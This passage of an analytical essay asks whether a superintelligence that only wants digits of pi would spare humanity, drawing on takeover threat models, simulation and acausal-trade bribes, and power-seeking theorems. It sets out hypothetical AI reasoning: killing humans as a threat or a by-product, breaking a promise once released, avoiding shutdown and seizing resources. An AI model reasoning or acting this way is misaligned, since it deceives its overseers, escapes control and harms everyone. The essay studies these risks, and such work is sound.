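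A machine that wants the longest possible run of digits also needs matter to write them on. Jessica Taylor's 2025 essay *On eating the sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. If the machine took the Sun apart to make memory, there would be no sunlight left for Earth. Leaving Earth intact would then mean giving up about 3 × 10^-6 of the available mass, a share some 6,600 times larger than the share of sunlight it would give up by letting Earth keep its light. Once the machine had spread to other stars, either sacrifice would be a much smaller share of its total resources, though it would amount to just as many digits.

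### "Space is big"

Since all these shares are tiny, one might reply that the machine could go to the asteroid belt, where it would find plenty of metal and constant sunlight, and ignore the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a version of this argument to the physicist Frank Tipler, who thinks resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) compares the Sun's light to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods group LVMH and had about $170 billion. The Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks for it. He could easily spend it on something he wanted, and his wealth has little effect on whether he wants to keep it.

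Abundant energy would not make such a machine generous. A pi-maximiser with an entire star would still rank a plan that yields 10^60 digits above one that yields half a billionth fewer. Soares adds that the machine doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the living Earth, because it can harvest both. It would gain from harvesting the Earth if the energy available there exceeded the energy needed to collect it, however much energy it had elsewhere.

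But Arnault also wouldn't fly across the world to collect $77, because the trip would cost more than that. Similarly, even a machine with no generosity would leave the Earth alone if harvesting it used more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that this would be a good reason, but they think it is implausible that harvesting would use more than it yields, since humans already gain a surplus from the land with far cruder tools. They are probably right about farmland and forests. It is less clear that harvesting human bodies would yield a surplus, because they are spread over every continent and people would resist.

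The objection hardly works for sunlight, because the machine wouldn't have to come to Earth to take it. It would build collectors around the Sun for its own purposes, and the Earth would freeze once they blocked the light. Leaving people alone would then not be enough to keep them alive. The machine would have to deliberately leave a gap in the collectors for them, and Yudkowsky argues that it would do so only if it wanted something the gap provided.

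People could also live on far less than a planet's worth of sunlight. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is about 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output. This leaves out the farms and machinery that would turn the energy into food, but even a thousand times as much power would be a small fraction of what the machine would lose by leaving a gap in the collectors. Needing so little helps people only if the machine has some reason to spare the energy, because even 800 gigawatts could be used to compute more digits.

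A better version of the reply is about timing. Machinery might double every month in the asteroid belt but only every two months on Earth, perhaps because people keep getting in the way. After ten months, one unit would become 1,024 units in space but only 32 on Earth. A sensible pi-maximiser would send its machines to space first, because using them on Earth would slow the more productive project in space. The theorem's first condition covers this by requiring that the harvest use only resources the project leaves idle.

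That would give people time, but only until the machine had more equipment than it could use in the belt. The example also starts with a unit of machinery already in space. A real pi-maximiser would start on Earth, where all its chips, factories and power stations are, and would have to build a large industry here before it could leave.

### Heat

That industry could kill people even if the machine never took anything they needed, because almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity currently produces about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible beside the 2.7 watts of extra warming from greenhouse gases. But if energy use grew by about 1% a year, waste heat could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024).

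They use a simple formula that balances the energy reaching the surface against the energy leaving it:

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is the surface temperature in kelvin without waste heat, and ΔT is the warming. Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share of that sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. With T₀ at 288 kelvin, or 15°C, warming the Earth by 10 degrees requires about 35 watts per square metre, nearly 900 times the present figure. Raising the average temperature to the boiling point of water requires about 430 watts per square metre, or 11,000 times the present figure.

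If energy use grows 1% a year, humanity will take nearly 700 years to reach the first of these levels. A pi-maximiser that started from humanity's present energy use and doubled it every month would reach the first level in ten months and the second less than four months later. Nobody knows whether machinery could spread that fast. MIRI thinks the Earth could easily become uninhabitable within a few months of a superintelligence starting to build self-copying machinery.

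The formula is crude because it holds the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity fixed. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with earlier climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54, so it may underestimate the warming.

The warming also depends on the energy source. Solar panels on the ground use light that has already reached the Earth, so they add heat only by absorbing what the surface would have reflected. The formula puts the maximum warming from them at about 27 degrees, if panels that reflected nothing covered the whole planet, which would leave nowhere to grow food. The warming from nuclear reactors and power beamed down from space has no such limit.

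The machine would have some reason to keep cool, because the minimum energy for erasing a bit rises with temperature. But 27 degrees of warming would raise that minimum by only 9%. John Clark Levin points out in a 2026 LessWrong post that electronics can survive in many more climates than humans can. A temperature that suited the chips could easily be fatal to humans.

The machine would give up little by avoiding all this. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. As a check on that figure, a month is about 2 × 10^-11 of the roughly five billion years that the Sun's remaining fuel will last.

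Greenblatt expects that AIs with effectively all the power, no concern for humans and no outside incentive to spare them would kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of industry. He thinks this outcome is less likely in AI takeovers generally, mostly because the AI may have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. A pi-maximiser that saw no gain in sparing people wouldn't delay its work by even an hour to do so.

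A delay would matter far more if several powerful machines were expanding at once. In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano says that expanding a few days faster hardly changes the total the machines can eventually get, but it can give one of them a much larger share. He thinks conflict between such machines is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and that by-products of rapid industry are a much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. He is less worried about an indifferent machine killing people for their resources.

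### Humans as a threat

Levin thinks people would resist desperately as the AI's industry warmed the oceans, and that the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the danger. On this view, the heat might never kill everyone, because the industry would provoke a war first.

Humans could also threaten the machine without fighting it. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. The new one might want something other than digits, and it would be a far more dangerous opponent than its makers. He thinks killing everyone would probably be easier than protecting all the machine's equipment from whatever humanity might build next.

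A small risk of this sort can outweigh everything the machine could gain from the Earth's sunlight. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans will end the whole project if it leaves them alone. That costs it 10^-6 of its expected digits, compared with 4.5 × 10^-10 for the sunlight, so the threat is about 2,200 times more important. The sunlight figure comes from geometry, but the one in a million is a guess. The result changes in direct proportion to it, and to the share of the project that humans could destroy:

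| Chance that humans succeed | Share of digits they destroy | Cost compared with Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | all | 2,200 times as much |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 22 times as much |
| 1 in a billion | all | 2.2 times as much |
| 1 in a trillion | all | about 1/450 as much |

The comparison also changes if matter is the limiting resource. Leaving the whole Earth intact would then mean giving up about three times as much as the expected loss from a one-in-a-million threat to everything.

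Christiano thinks humans would be very unlikely to cause a powerful machine serious trouble. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below one in a billion. Another commenter responds to Soares's point about safeguards by arguing that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with human bodies. If so, the machine could watch everyone for ever and wouldn't need to kill people to be safe from them.

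This is a strong objection to the idea that a secure superintelligence would kill humans out of caution. It works best for a machine already far ahead of humans. A weaker one might not be able to build reliable guards, and people would be a greater threat to it in the meantime. But even a machine with guards everywhere could still use the sunlight people need to power the computation of more digits.

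The risks of war can also protect people for a while, even after the machine becomes self-sufficient, because it might lose, or win but have its factories destroyed. Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies during the transition. Under the decision rule, both are reasons to cooperate.

Suppose the machine estimates that humans have a one in a million chance of stopping it if it leaves them alone, and a one in a hundred thousand chance if it attacks. It would then expect to lose about 10^-6 of its digits by leaving them alone and 10^-5 by attacking. The sunlight at stake is too small to change this comparison, so the machine leaves them alone.

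Both risks would shrink as the machine grew stronger, while the Earth's share of the Sun's light would stay the same. Once each risk had fallen to one in a trillion, the sunlight would be worth about 450 times as much as avoiding either risk, and the machine would close the gap in its collectors that let light reach the Earth.

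## Could it still have reasons to keep humans alive?

A pi-maximiser would have to give up very little to spare humans. If Greenblatt is right that it would lose less than a billionth of its resources, any benefit from keeping humans alive that raised its expected digits by a billionth would be reason enough to do so. But if living people added no digits, it would have no reason to give up even that much.

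A pi-maximiser might keep humans alive if doing so gained it more digits. Someone outside its world might reward mercy, or other civilisations might offer it something in exchange for sparing humans. Humans might also be worth studying, or the machine might have made a promise while it was weak. These reasons could lead it to keep eight billion free people, a few hundred captives or a file of brain scans, and it would choose whichever brought the largest net gain in digits.

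### Rewards from outside a simulation

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation, where another superintelligence generates everything it perceives. It would then have reason to do whatever it thought its simulators wanted. In *Superintelligence* he calls this "anthropic capture".

This could influence an agent that counts only digits. A simulated pi-maximiser would still want a long run of digits in physical memory. All the physical memory would be in the simulators' world, so they could offer it some.

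In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed creating this situation on purpose. He promised publicly that if humanity ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate a hostile AI that humanity might have built instead, and switch that AI off if it destroyed the simulated humans. A real hostile AI could then never be sure it wasn't simulated. Turchin (2021) describes Nelson's plan in *Message to Any Future AI*, a paper addressed to the AI itself. He expects any self-improving AI to read what people have written about AI, so he offers it about forty arguments for keeping humans alive. He estimates that publishing them raises humanity's chances of survival by about 1%.

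Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replaces Nelson's threat with a reward, partly because a clever agent might refuse to give in to threats. In this proposal, humans succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, and settle much of the universe. They then run many simulations of civilisations on the verge of building AI, realistic enough to fool a machine that has only just become able to take over. A simulated machine that takes over and spares its humans gets ten planets in the real universe, whereas one that kills them can expect at most a server to run on.

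Let *s* be the probability that the machine is in one of these simulations, and suppose that otherwise its world is real. Sparing the Earth earns it ten planets if it is simulated and costs it one if it isn't, so it spares the Earth when

10*s* > 1 − *s*

or when *s* is above 1/11, about 9%. It doesn't need to care about humans at all. It only needs to think that there is a reasonable chance of a reward.

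Before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is simulated, the machine has to commit itself never to harm the humans on Earth. Matolcsi's simulators can see into its mind and reward only machines that commit first, so waiting to learn more would lose it the reward. Bostrom notes that information never has negative value in standard models, but that these models assume other agents can't see into the agent's mind. The machine would still be bound by its commitment if it later became certain that its world was real.

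One planet may be far too small a reward, however, because living humans could slow the machine's expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Even in a single supercluster, that fraction of the planets and other condensed matter would be about 130 million Earths, or roughly four for every second of the year, so ten planets would make up for about two and a half seconds of delay. Matolcsi replies that the simulators could find out how much a machine expected to lose and give it more than that, using less than a ten-millionth of their resources.

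### What the simulators might want instead

The calculation above assumes that simulators would reward mercy. Soares sees no particular reason to expect this. They might instead reward a machine for pursuing its own goal well, which for a pi-maximiser would mean turning the Earth into computer memory.

Suppose that these simulators also pay ten planets, and that the machine gives them a probability of *k*. Sparing the Earth now pays only if

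10*s* − 10*k* > 1 − *s* − *k*

With *s* at 20% and *k* at zero, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.8, so the machine spares the Earth. If *k* rises to 15%, the left side falls to 0.5 and the right side to 0.65, so the machine doesn't spare it. When *s* and *k* are equal, the two rewards cancel out, and only the planet the machine could lose in the real world affects its decision. Simulators who want something unrelated, such as gold obelisks, don't cancel either reward, but the more likely they are, the less likely the merciful ones become.

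Turchin argues that the two sides don't balance, because killing everyone is irreversible, while a machine that spares humans can still kill them later if it learns that its simulators want that. This gives the machine a good reason to wait while it expects to learn more about who the simulators are. It is a weaker reason to spare humans permanently, because waiting has drawbacks and no benefit once no discovery could change the decision. Detailed records would also let the machine rebuild something like humanity, which makes the killing less irreversible from its point of view.

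Matolcsi expects mercy because anyone who simulates the Earth just before superintelligence arrives is probably closely connected with it. The obvious candidates are the descendants of humans who succeeded and the descendants of AIs that took over, and he thinks the humans have at least as much reason to run such simulations. A commenter under his post objects that victorious AIs could also run simulations, so that their younger selves would feel safe in ignoring the humans' offer. Matolcsi answers that the simulations take few resources compared with the prizes. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI with a goal like the pi-maximiser's would never give up more for the Earth than the Earth was worth to it.

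All this depends on guesses about beings that nobody has observed. The machine might guess better than we can, but we can't tell whether its guesses would give it a reason to keep humans alive.

Simulators descended from humans would at least care how people fared, and Matolcsi suggests rough rewards for the machine. He would give it ten planets for leaving people alone and free on Earth, with a deduction for anyone killed in the takeover, and up to ten more for improvements that he approved of and the inhabitants didn't really object to. He would give it only two if a smaller free population survived, or if it killed everyone but kept running their minds as software.

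With these payments, a pi-maximiser might still choose to keep scans of people instead of sparing them. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, so that payments and losses count equally. If leaving people on Earth means giving up one planet, it gains nine by sparing them and nearly two by scanning them. But if the delay raises the loss to twelve planets, it would lose two by sparing them and still gain nearly two by scanning them, so it would kill everybody and keep the scans.

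### Deals without contact

Matolcsi says his plan is basically acausal trade, a deal between parties that can't communicate or affect each other. For example, humans might build a friendly superintelligence in one world while a pi-maximiser takes over in another. If each side can work out how the other makes decisions, the humans can store some digits of pi and the machine can spare people, each because it predicts that the other will do its part. The LessWrong discussion *Rolf Nelson: How to deter a rogue AI* similarly recasts Nelson's threat as cooperation among many friendly and hostile AIs that all simulate one another.

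Pi creates a difficulty here because only the longest run of digits counts, whereas paperclips in two universes add up. If both worlds exist, a run stored on ten planets in the humans' world adds nothing to a run that fills a supercluster in the machine's. The machine could gain only if its goal scored each world separately and combined the scores, or if it counted every copy. The difficulty disappears if only one of the worlds is real and the machine doesn't know which, because the expected number of digits is then already an average over both.

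Soares argues at length against the hope that clever decision theory will save humanity. He accepts that agents can cooperate without contact, but says they do so only to get more of what they want. A paperclip maximiser that gains nothing by sparing its makers will turn them into paperclips, whatever decision theory it uses. Likewise, a superintelligence that wanted only digits of pi would need somebody somewhere to offer it more digits in return for sparing humans.

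Soares also doubts that the survivors would have enough to trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches in which chance events turn out differently. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without thinking that it succeeds in 20% of the branches, because the outcome may already be nearly certain, with people not knowing which it is. Soares considers a case in which success would take 75 lucky coin tosses. The successful branches would then have a weight of 2^−75, or about one part in 4 × 10^22, and even if the survivors offered all their matter, they would struggle to get a single star for the humans in the other branches.

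Matolcsi replies that the payers needn't have split off from our world so recently. They could come from a branch that separated 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same plan. He also doubts that the outcome is as nearly fixed as Soares suggests, since chance events decades ago affected who was born. If that randomness could hardly change the result, he argues, it is hard to see why Soares thinks his own work on AI safety matters.

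After Matolcsi proposed a bet, Soares conceded two points. He had worried, among other things, that those offering planets would have to divide them among an enormous number of imaginable AIs. He accepted that they could instead watch for real species in their own territory that were about to launch a dangerous AI, and use those as their sample. He also accepted that AIs should be willing to take such offers if the simulations were convincing.

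It is uncertain whether anyone would want to make this trade. People who think value grows in proportion to the number of planets would see ten planets for one as a bad deal. Matolcsi wants to make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he has publicly committed himself to it. Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory, doubts that such a commitment can bind anyone's future self. He compares it to a child's vow to spend any later fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi says the child might well keep the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the fortune.

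Not every superintelligence would take part in acausal trade. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who do well by the standards of an acausal decision theory won't necessarily acquire more resources. The AI that takes over might care only about digits that its own actions cause, and it would then ignore an offer from another universe. Such an AI may still think that it is in one of the simulations, which is one reason Matolcsi wants his descendants to actually run them.

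### People or records?

Most of these problems would not arise if the pi-maximiser met the buyer directly. If it encountered an alien civilisation at the edge of its territory, the aliens could give it physical memory in exchange for humans, and it could use that memory to compute more digits.

*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes such a sale as the most plausible story its authors know in which humans go on living after a superintelligence arrives. In that story, though, the AI has killed everyone and sells only the data it kept about them. The aliens run digital copies of humans for their own purposes, perhaps in a kind of zoo, which the authors don't consider a happy ending.

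The machine would have good reason to prefer records to living people because it might have to wait a very long time to meet aliens. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away. Even if both sides spread at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years. Keeping people alive that long would mean giving up light, land and some freedom to build. Records would take up very little room. If a complete scan of one brain needs 10^20 bits, or about 12 million terabytes, scans of all eight billion people would fit in eight tonnes of memory at the storage density that Sandberg and colleagues think achievable.

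The same comparison is a problem for the idea that humans would be worth studying. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) suggests that a curious superintelligence might keep a populated Earth as an "organism lab" while it mined the asteroids and colonised other planets. A pi-maximiser lacks this curiosity, since it wants knowledge only to get more digits. Turchin describes the artist George Widener, who makes complex pictures out of digits that he thinks only a future AI will be able to solve. Widener hopes the pictures will give the AI a reason to preserve people as entertainment, but a pi-maximiser would have no use for entertainment, even in the form of digits.

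The machine could still want to know how evolved species think. If it expected to meet aliens, humans would be its only nearby example of evolved intelligence, and studying them might help it to bargain or fight. Bostrom explains that formal models measure the value of such information as the difference between what an agent expects to achieve with it and without it, if the agent decides as well as it can in each case. Suppose that studying humans would raise the expected number of digits by a millionth, while sparing them might lower it by a billionth. The gain would be a thousand times the loss, so the machine would study them first.

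But in return for that billionth, the machine would get only what it could learn from living people but not from their records. At first that might be a lot, because a scan doesn't show how a society will develop over the next few centuries. It would learn less from later observations, and it could run copies of people as often as it liked, under any conditions. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilisations to have mostly "seen it all", with little left to gain from further exploration. Once observing another century of human history was unlikely to change any of its decisions, the machine would have no reason to keep people alive for it.

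The research wouldn't protect people's welfare even while it lasted. Laboratories keep mice healthy when an experiment requires it, but some experiments require making them sick or killing them. A machine interested in how evolved minds respond to defeat or hunger could learn more from frightened, hungry people than from contented ones. It would also need far fewer than eight billion people. The supplement predicts that an AI that valued humans as historical relics would be no kinder, since it could preserve their brains "in amber" or record in a file how their atoms used to be arranged.

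### Promises made while weak

A young pi-maximiser might promise to leave humans alone if they release it. Suppose that they will release it only if they predict that it will keep its word, that their prediction is right with probability *p*, and that keeping the promise costs a share *f* of the digits it could otherwise compute. If they don't release it, it computes nothing. A machine that would keep its word can expect *p*(1 − *f*), and one that would break it can expect 1 − *p*, because it gets out only when they are wrong. Being a machine that keeps its word is therefore better when

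*p* > 1 / (2 − *f*)

If the machine has promised half of everything, keeping the promise is worthwhile only if the humans are right more than two thirds of the time. If it has promised only a billionth, their accuracy has to exceed 50% by only about one part in four billion.

This calculation compares the two kinds of machine before the humans have decided. Once they have released it and can't stop it, it gets more digits by breaking its promise. A version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a transparent box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The second box always contains a thousand dollars. You can see the million, so taking both gets you a thousand dollars more. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both as the rational choice, although most people who do so leave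 with only a thousand dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking one, because people who do that usually end up richer.

A pi-maximiser that would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would also break its promise, unless it had already made keeping its word a terminal goal, as Bostrom suggests an agent might do to gain others' trust. In another footnote, about an agent that no longer has serious rivals, he allows that a binding commitment could still hold after it became inconvenient. The machine would then keep its promise even if breaking it would produce more digits of pi.

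Even a machine that took one box might break its promise, because it might conclude that the humans' decision didn't depend on whether it would keep its word. They might have released it because a competitor was close behind, or after looking at code they didn't understand. Soares expects the machine to reach this conclusion and break its promise. If keeping the promise means giving up a billionth of its digits, doing so is worthwhile if there is even slightly more than a one-in-a-billion chance that the promise got it released. But the machine could later study exactly what its makers had checked, and Soares thinks it could lower its estimate of that chance to below 10^−24, which takes about as much evidence as seeing a coin land heads 80 times in a row.

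He adds that people who understood an AI well enough to verify such a promise could probably build one that was on their side from the start. That may be an overstatement, since checking for a single rule against killing people could be easier than giving a machine all human values. People would still need to be sure that no hidden part of the machine would later delete the rule.

They would also have to choose the rule carefully. Matolcsi asks for people to live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, with only enough interference to stop them from wiping themselves out. If the machine had promised only that humanity would survive, it could keep that promise with 800 people in a sealed shelter, whose bodies would use about 80 kilowatts in total.

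## Does the result depend on choosing pi?

Very little of the argument so far depends on pi itself. A machine that wanted digits of the square root of 2 would need the same chips and sunlight, and people would be just as much in its way. The argument depends on three features of the goal: it gives humans no weight, no number of digits is enough, and computing more of them can use almost any matter or energy. Changing one of these features can change what happens to people, sometimes in unexpected ways.

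### Changing the goal

A goal that one computer could achieve would give a machine much less reason to seize resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia doesn't need to hoard resources or make herself smarter, and doing so would delay the milk. Computing a fixed number of digits is a similarly modest goal, although Bostrom worries that the machine might keep checking its answer.

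But a goal can require very little equipment and still never be finished. Suppose a machine wants one computer to display the first thousand digits of pi for as many years as possible. If accidents and people together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the computer each year, it will last about 1,000 years on average. Guards and spare parts that cut the risk to one in a million would raise that to a million years. The machine would want those guards, partly to stop people from unplugging the computer.

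A deadline also limits what a machine has reason to build. Suppose it wants as many digits as possible within *T* months and cares about nothing after that. It spends the first *t* months only on building hardware, which doubles every month, and then computes with all of it. If computing speed is the limit, the number of digits is roughly proportional to

2^*t* × (*T* − *t*)

which is largest when the machine leaves itself 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, months for computing. With a deadline less than six weeks away, it should therefore start computing at once and build nothing.

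With a year, it would build for ten and a half months. Starting from one server like StorageReview's, it would end up with about 1,500, drawing 2.5 megawatts, which a town could spare. With three years, it would have 25 billion servers and use about twice as much power as humanity does today. These figures assume that hardware doubles every month, which is only a guess. If it doubled every week, the harmless six weeks would shrink to ten days. The machine would also have no reason to care about the state of the planet after the deadline, since nothing that happened then could affect its score.

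Some goals would require living humans. For example, a machine might want people to recite as many digits of pi as possible. It could never replace human labour, because only human recitation would count. It would want people to be numerous, long-lived and well fed, but it would also want them to recite for every waking hour.

Restricting the materials on which digits count would give people only limited protection. If only digits engraved on gold counted, the machine would have almost no use for the atoms in human bodies. But it would still need energy and machinery to find, refine and engrave the gold, so it would still have a use for the sunlight and land that keep people alive.

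### A machine at a junction

Omohundro and Bostrom thought that a very wide range of goals would lead an agent to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim for idealised agents. Their main example is a machine at a junction, where it can shut down, go left or go right. Slightly simplified, the choices lead to these permanent states:

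- Shut down: off.
- Go left: A.
- Go right: B or C, whichever the machine prefers.

Suppose the four final states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and the machine always heads for the state worth 4. That state is "off" in 6 of the orders, A in another 6, and B or C in the remaining 12. Staying on is therefore best in 18 of the 24 cases, and going right is best twice as often as going left.

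Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by this kind of count. They take any reward function, which assigns a number of points to each state, and swap the points among the states in every possible way. Whenever going left is best, swapping the points of A and B produces a case in which going right is best. So going right is best in at least as many cases as going left, and C adds some more. Shutdown is usually not the best choice because it leads to only one final state, so the argument doesn't need to assume that the machine has a human fear of death.

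"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the points for each state are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a machine that is off gets half a point per step on average. A machine that can choose between B and C can average two thirds of a point, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

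The result also depends on how far ahead the machine looks. If it cares only about the next state and the points are random in this way, it is equally likely to go left or right. Roughly the same would be true of a machine with a very close deadline. If it cares only about its average score in the long run, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where most ways of awarding points make it best not to die immediately, although most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

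These results apply to agents that act optimally in a finite world whose current state they can always observe, and show only that such agents tend to keep their options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

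### When can options be ranked by power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies a more general agent, which can value the final outcomes of its choices in any way. He defines one option as giving an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus others. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful option. If that option expands the range of distributions the agent can bring about in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

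Real options usually involve trade-offs, however, and then there may be no answer to which one gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12 and leaves each of the rest at 1 in 12.

Suppose an agent faces ten equally likely outcomes and can either rule one out or raise the chance of one to 1 in 4, with the rest staying equally likely. If it likes nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth, it should rule out the tenth, because it is then certain to get something it likes. Raising the chance of an outcome it likes would still leave a 1 in 12 chance of the one it hates. But if it likes only one outcome, it should raise the chance of that one, because 1 in 4 is better than 1 in 9. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no ranking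 of all options by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

The trade-off matters less if an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most agents to find this tempting, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying. He thinks the theory may predict little about a world where many powerful agents limit one another. The pi-maximiser would be tempted, because it could always use more digits and almost any world it didn't control would contain far fewer of them.

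One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But people who want to stay alive won't defer to a machine that wants their sunlight, so its power would conflict with theirs.

### Random desires

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion by giving Sia random desires. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than another to please her. He then proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, her desires are just as likely to favour one as the other, even if one is to exterminate humanity and the other is to take up gardening.

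He does find three biases in what Sia would choose. She is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The explanation for the last two is similar to the one for the result at the junction. If Sia keeps her desires, she can choose between two prizes, whereas if she changes them, her new desires will make her take a particular one. Two of the three possible outcomes therefore involve keeping her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, keeping them is best two times in three.

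But an agent that prefers having more choices may still risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Random desires make her more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the possible plans begin with playing. He also points out that an action can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

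Gallow's results differ so much from those of Turner's group partly because Gallow lets Sia care about which action she takes as well as what it leads to. He mentions a Sia who most wants to calculate digits of pi and might not want to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms. A pi-maximiser wouldn't share that reluctance, because it doesn't care how it spends its time.

Gallow also assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes some worlds from how much she likes others, which is true of few real goals. An agent that likes a world with 10^20 digits of pi will almost certainly like a world with one more digit. This regularity makes extra resources useful, since the same chips and energy bring the agent closer to many worlds it likes.

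### How much power would an agent want?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent might not pursue power even if power would help it, let alone pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system might have similar scruples. He makes much the same case in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, so the two papers amount to a single critique.

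His cleverest objection to the theorem by Turner and colleagues is a thought experiment. Suppose someone replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep. The machine can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most goals would lead the machine to go there. People could then avoid the danger just by telling the machine about Dreamland.

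One could reply that a sophisticated machine would see that these states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that it also undermines the original argument. If a thousand ways of counting sheep should count as one outcome, we can't infer much about what a machine would want from the number of states available to it if it stays on.

He also doubts that we can learn much about how an agent will behave by reshuffling its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Similarly, an AI system that learned its values from reasonable training might be very unlikely to end up with a random rearrangement of them. This is a strong objection to predicting real systems' goals by counting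 possible ones.

This doesn't affect the pi-maximiser, though, because the thought experiment specifies its goal, so nobody has to draw one at random or ask how many others resemble it. The machine would ignore Dreamland because counting sheep produces no digits, and it has none of the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing banks. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's general argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. The pi-maximiser's definition supplies one: an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected number of digits.

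So someone can doubt that most goals lead to catastrophe and still accept that wanting only digits of pi would. The pi-maximiser's behaviour is also not evidence that catastrophic goals are common.

### A very small weight on people

Giving the machine a slight concern for humans would change the result much more than replacing pi with another number. Let *D* be the number of digits the machine ends up with and *D*max the most it could attain. Let *H* be 1 if humans flourish and 0 if they don't. The machine now maximises the expected value of

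*U* = *D* / *D*max + *w* × *H*

where *w* is the weight it gives to human flourishing. Suppose people would flourish if it left a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth, and would die if it didn't. With *c* as the share of digits it would lose by leaving the gap, the two plans are worth

*U*(leave the gap) = 1 − *c* + *w*

*U*(close the gap) = 1

The machine leaves the gap if *w* is greater than *c*. If energy limits how many digits it can compute, *c* is the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, about 4.5 × 10^-10. A machine that gave human flourishing a billionth of the weight it gave to all its digits would therefore let the Earth keep its sunlight.

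The same machine would treat people badly in most other respects. It would let everyone die to raise its number of digits by a millionth. If it thought humans had a one-in-a-million chance of ending the whole project, it would want to remove them, because *w* would have to exceed about 10^-6 to outweigh that risk. A very small weight would therefore protect people mainly after the machine had become so secure that they posed almost no risk to it. The machine also wouldn't let them decide what happened to the rest of the Solar System, since that could reduce its digits by far more than a billionth.

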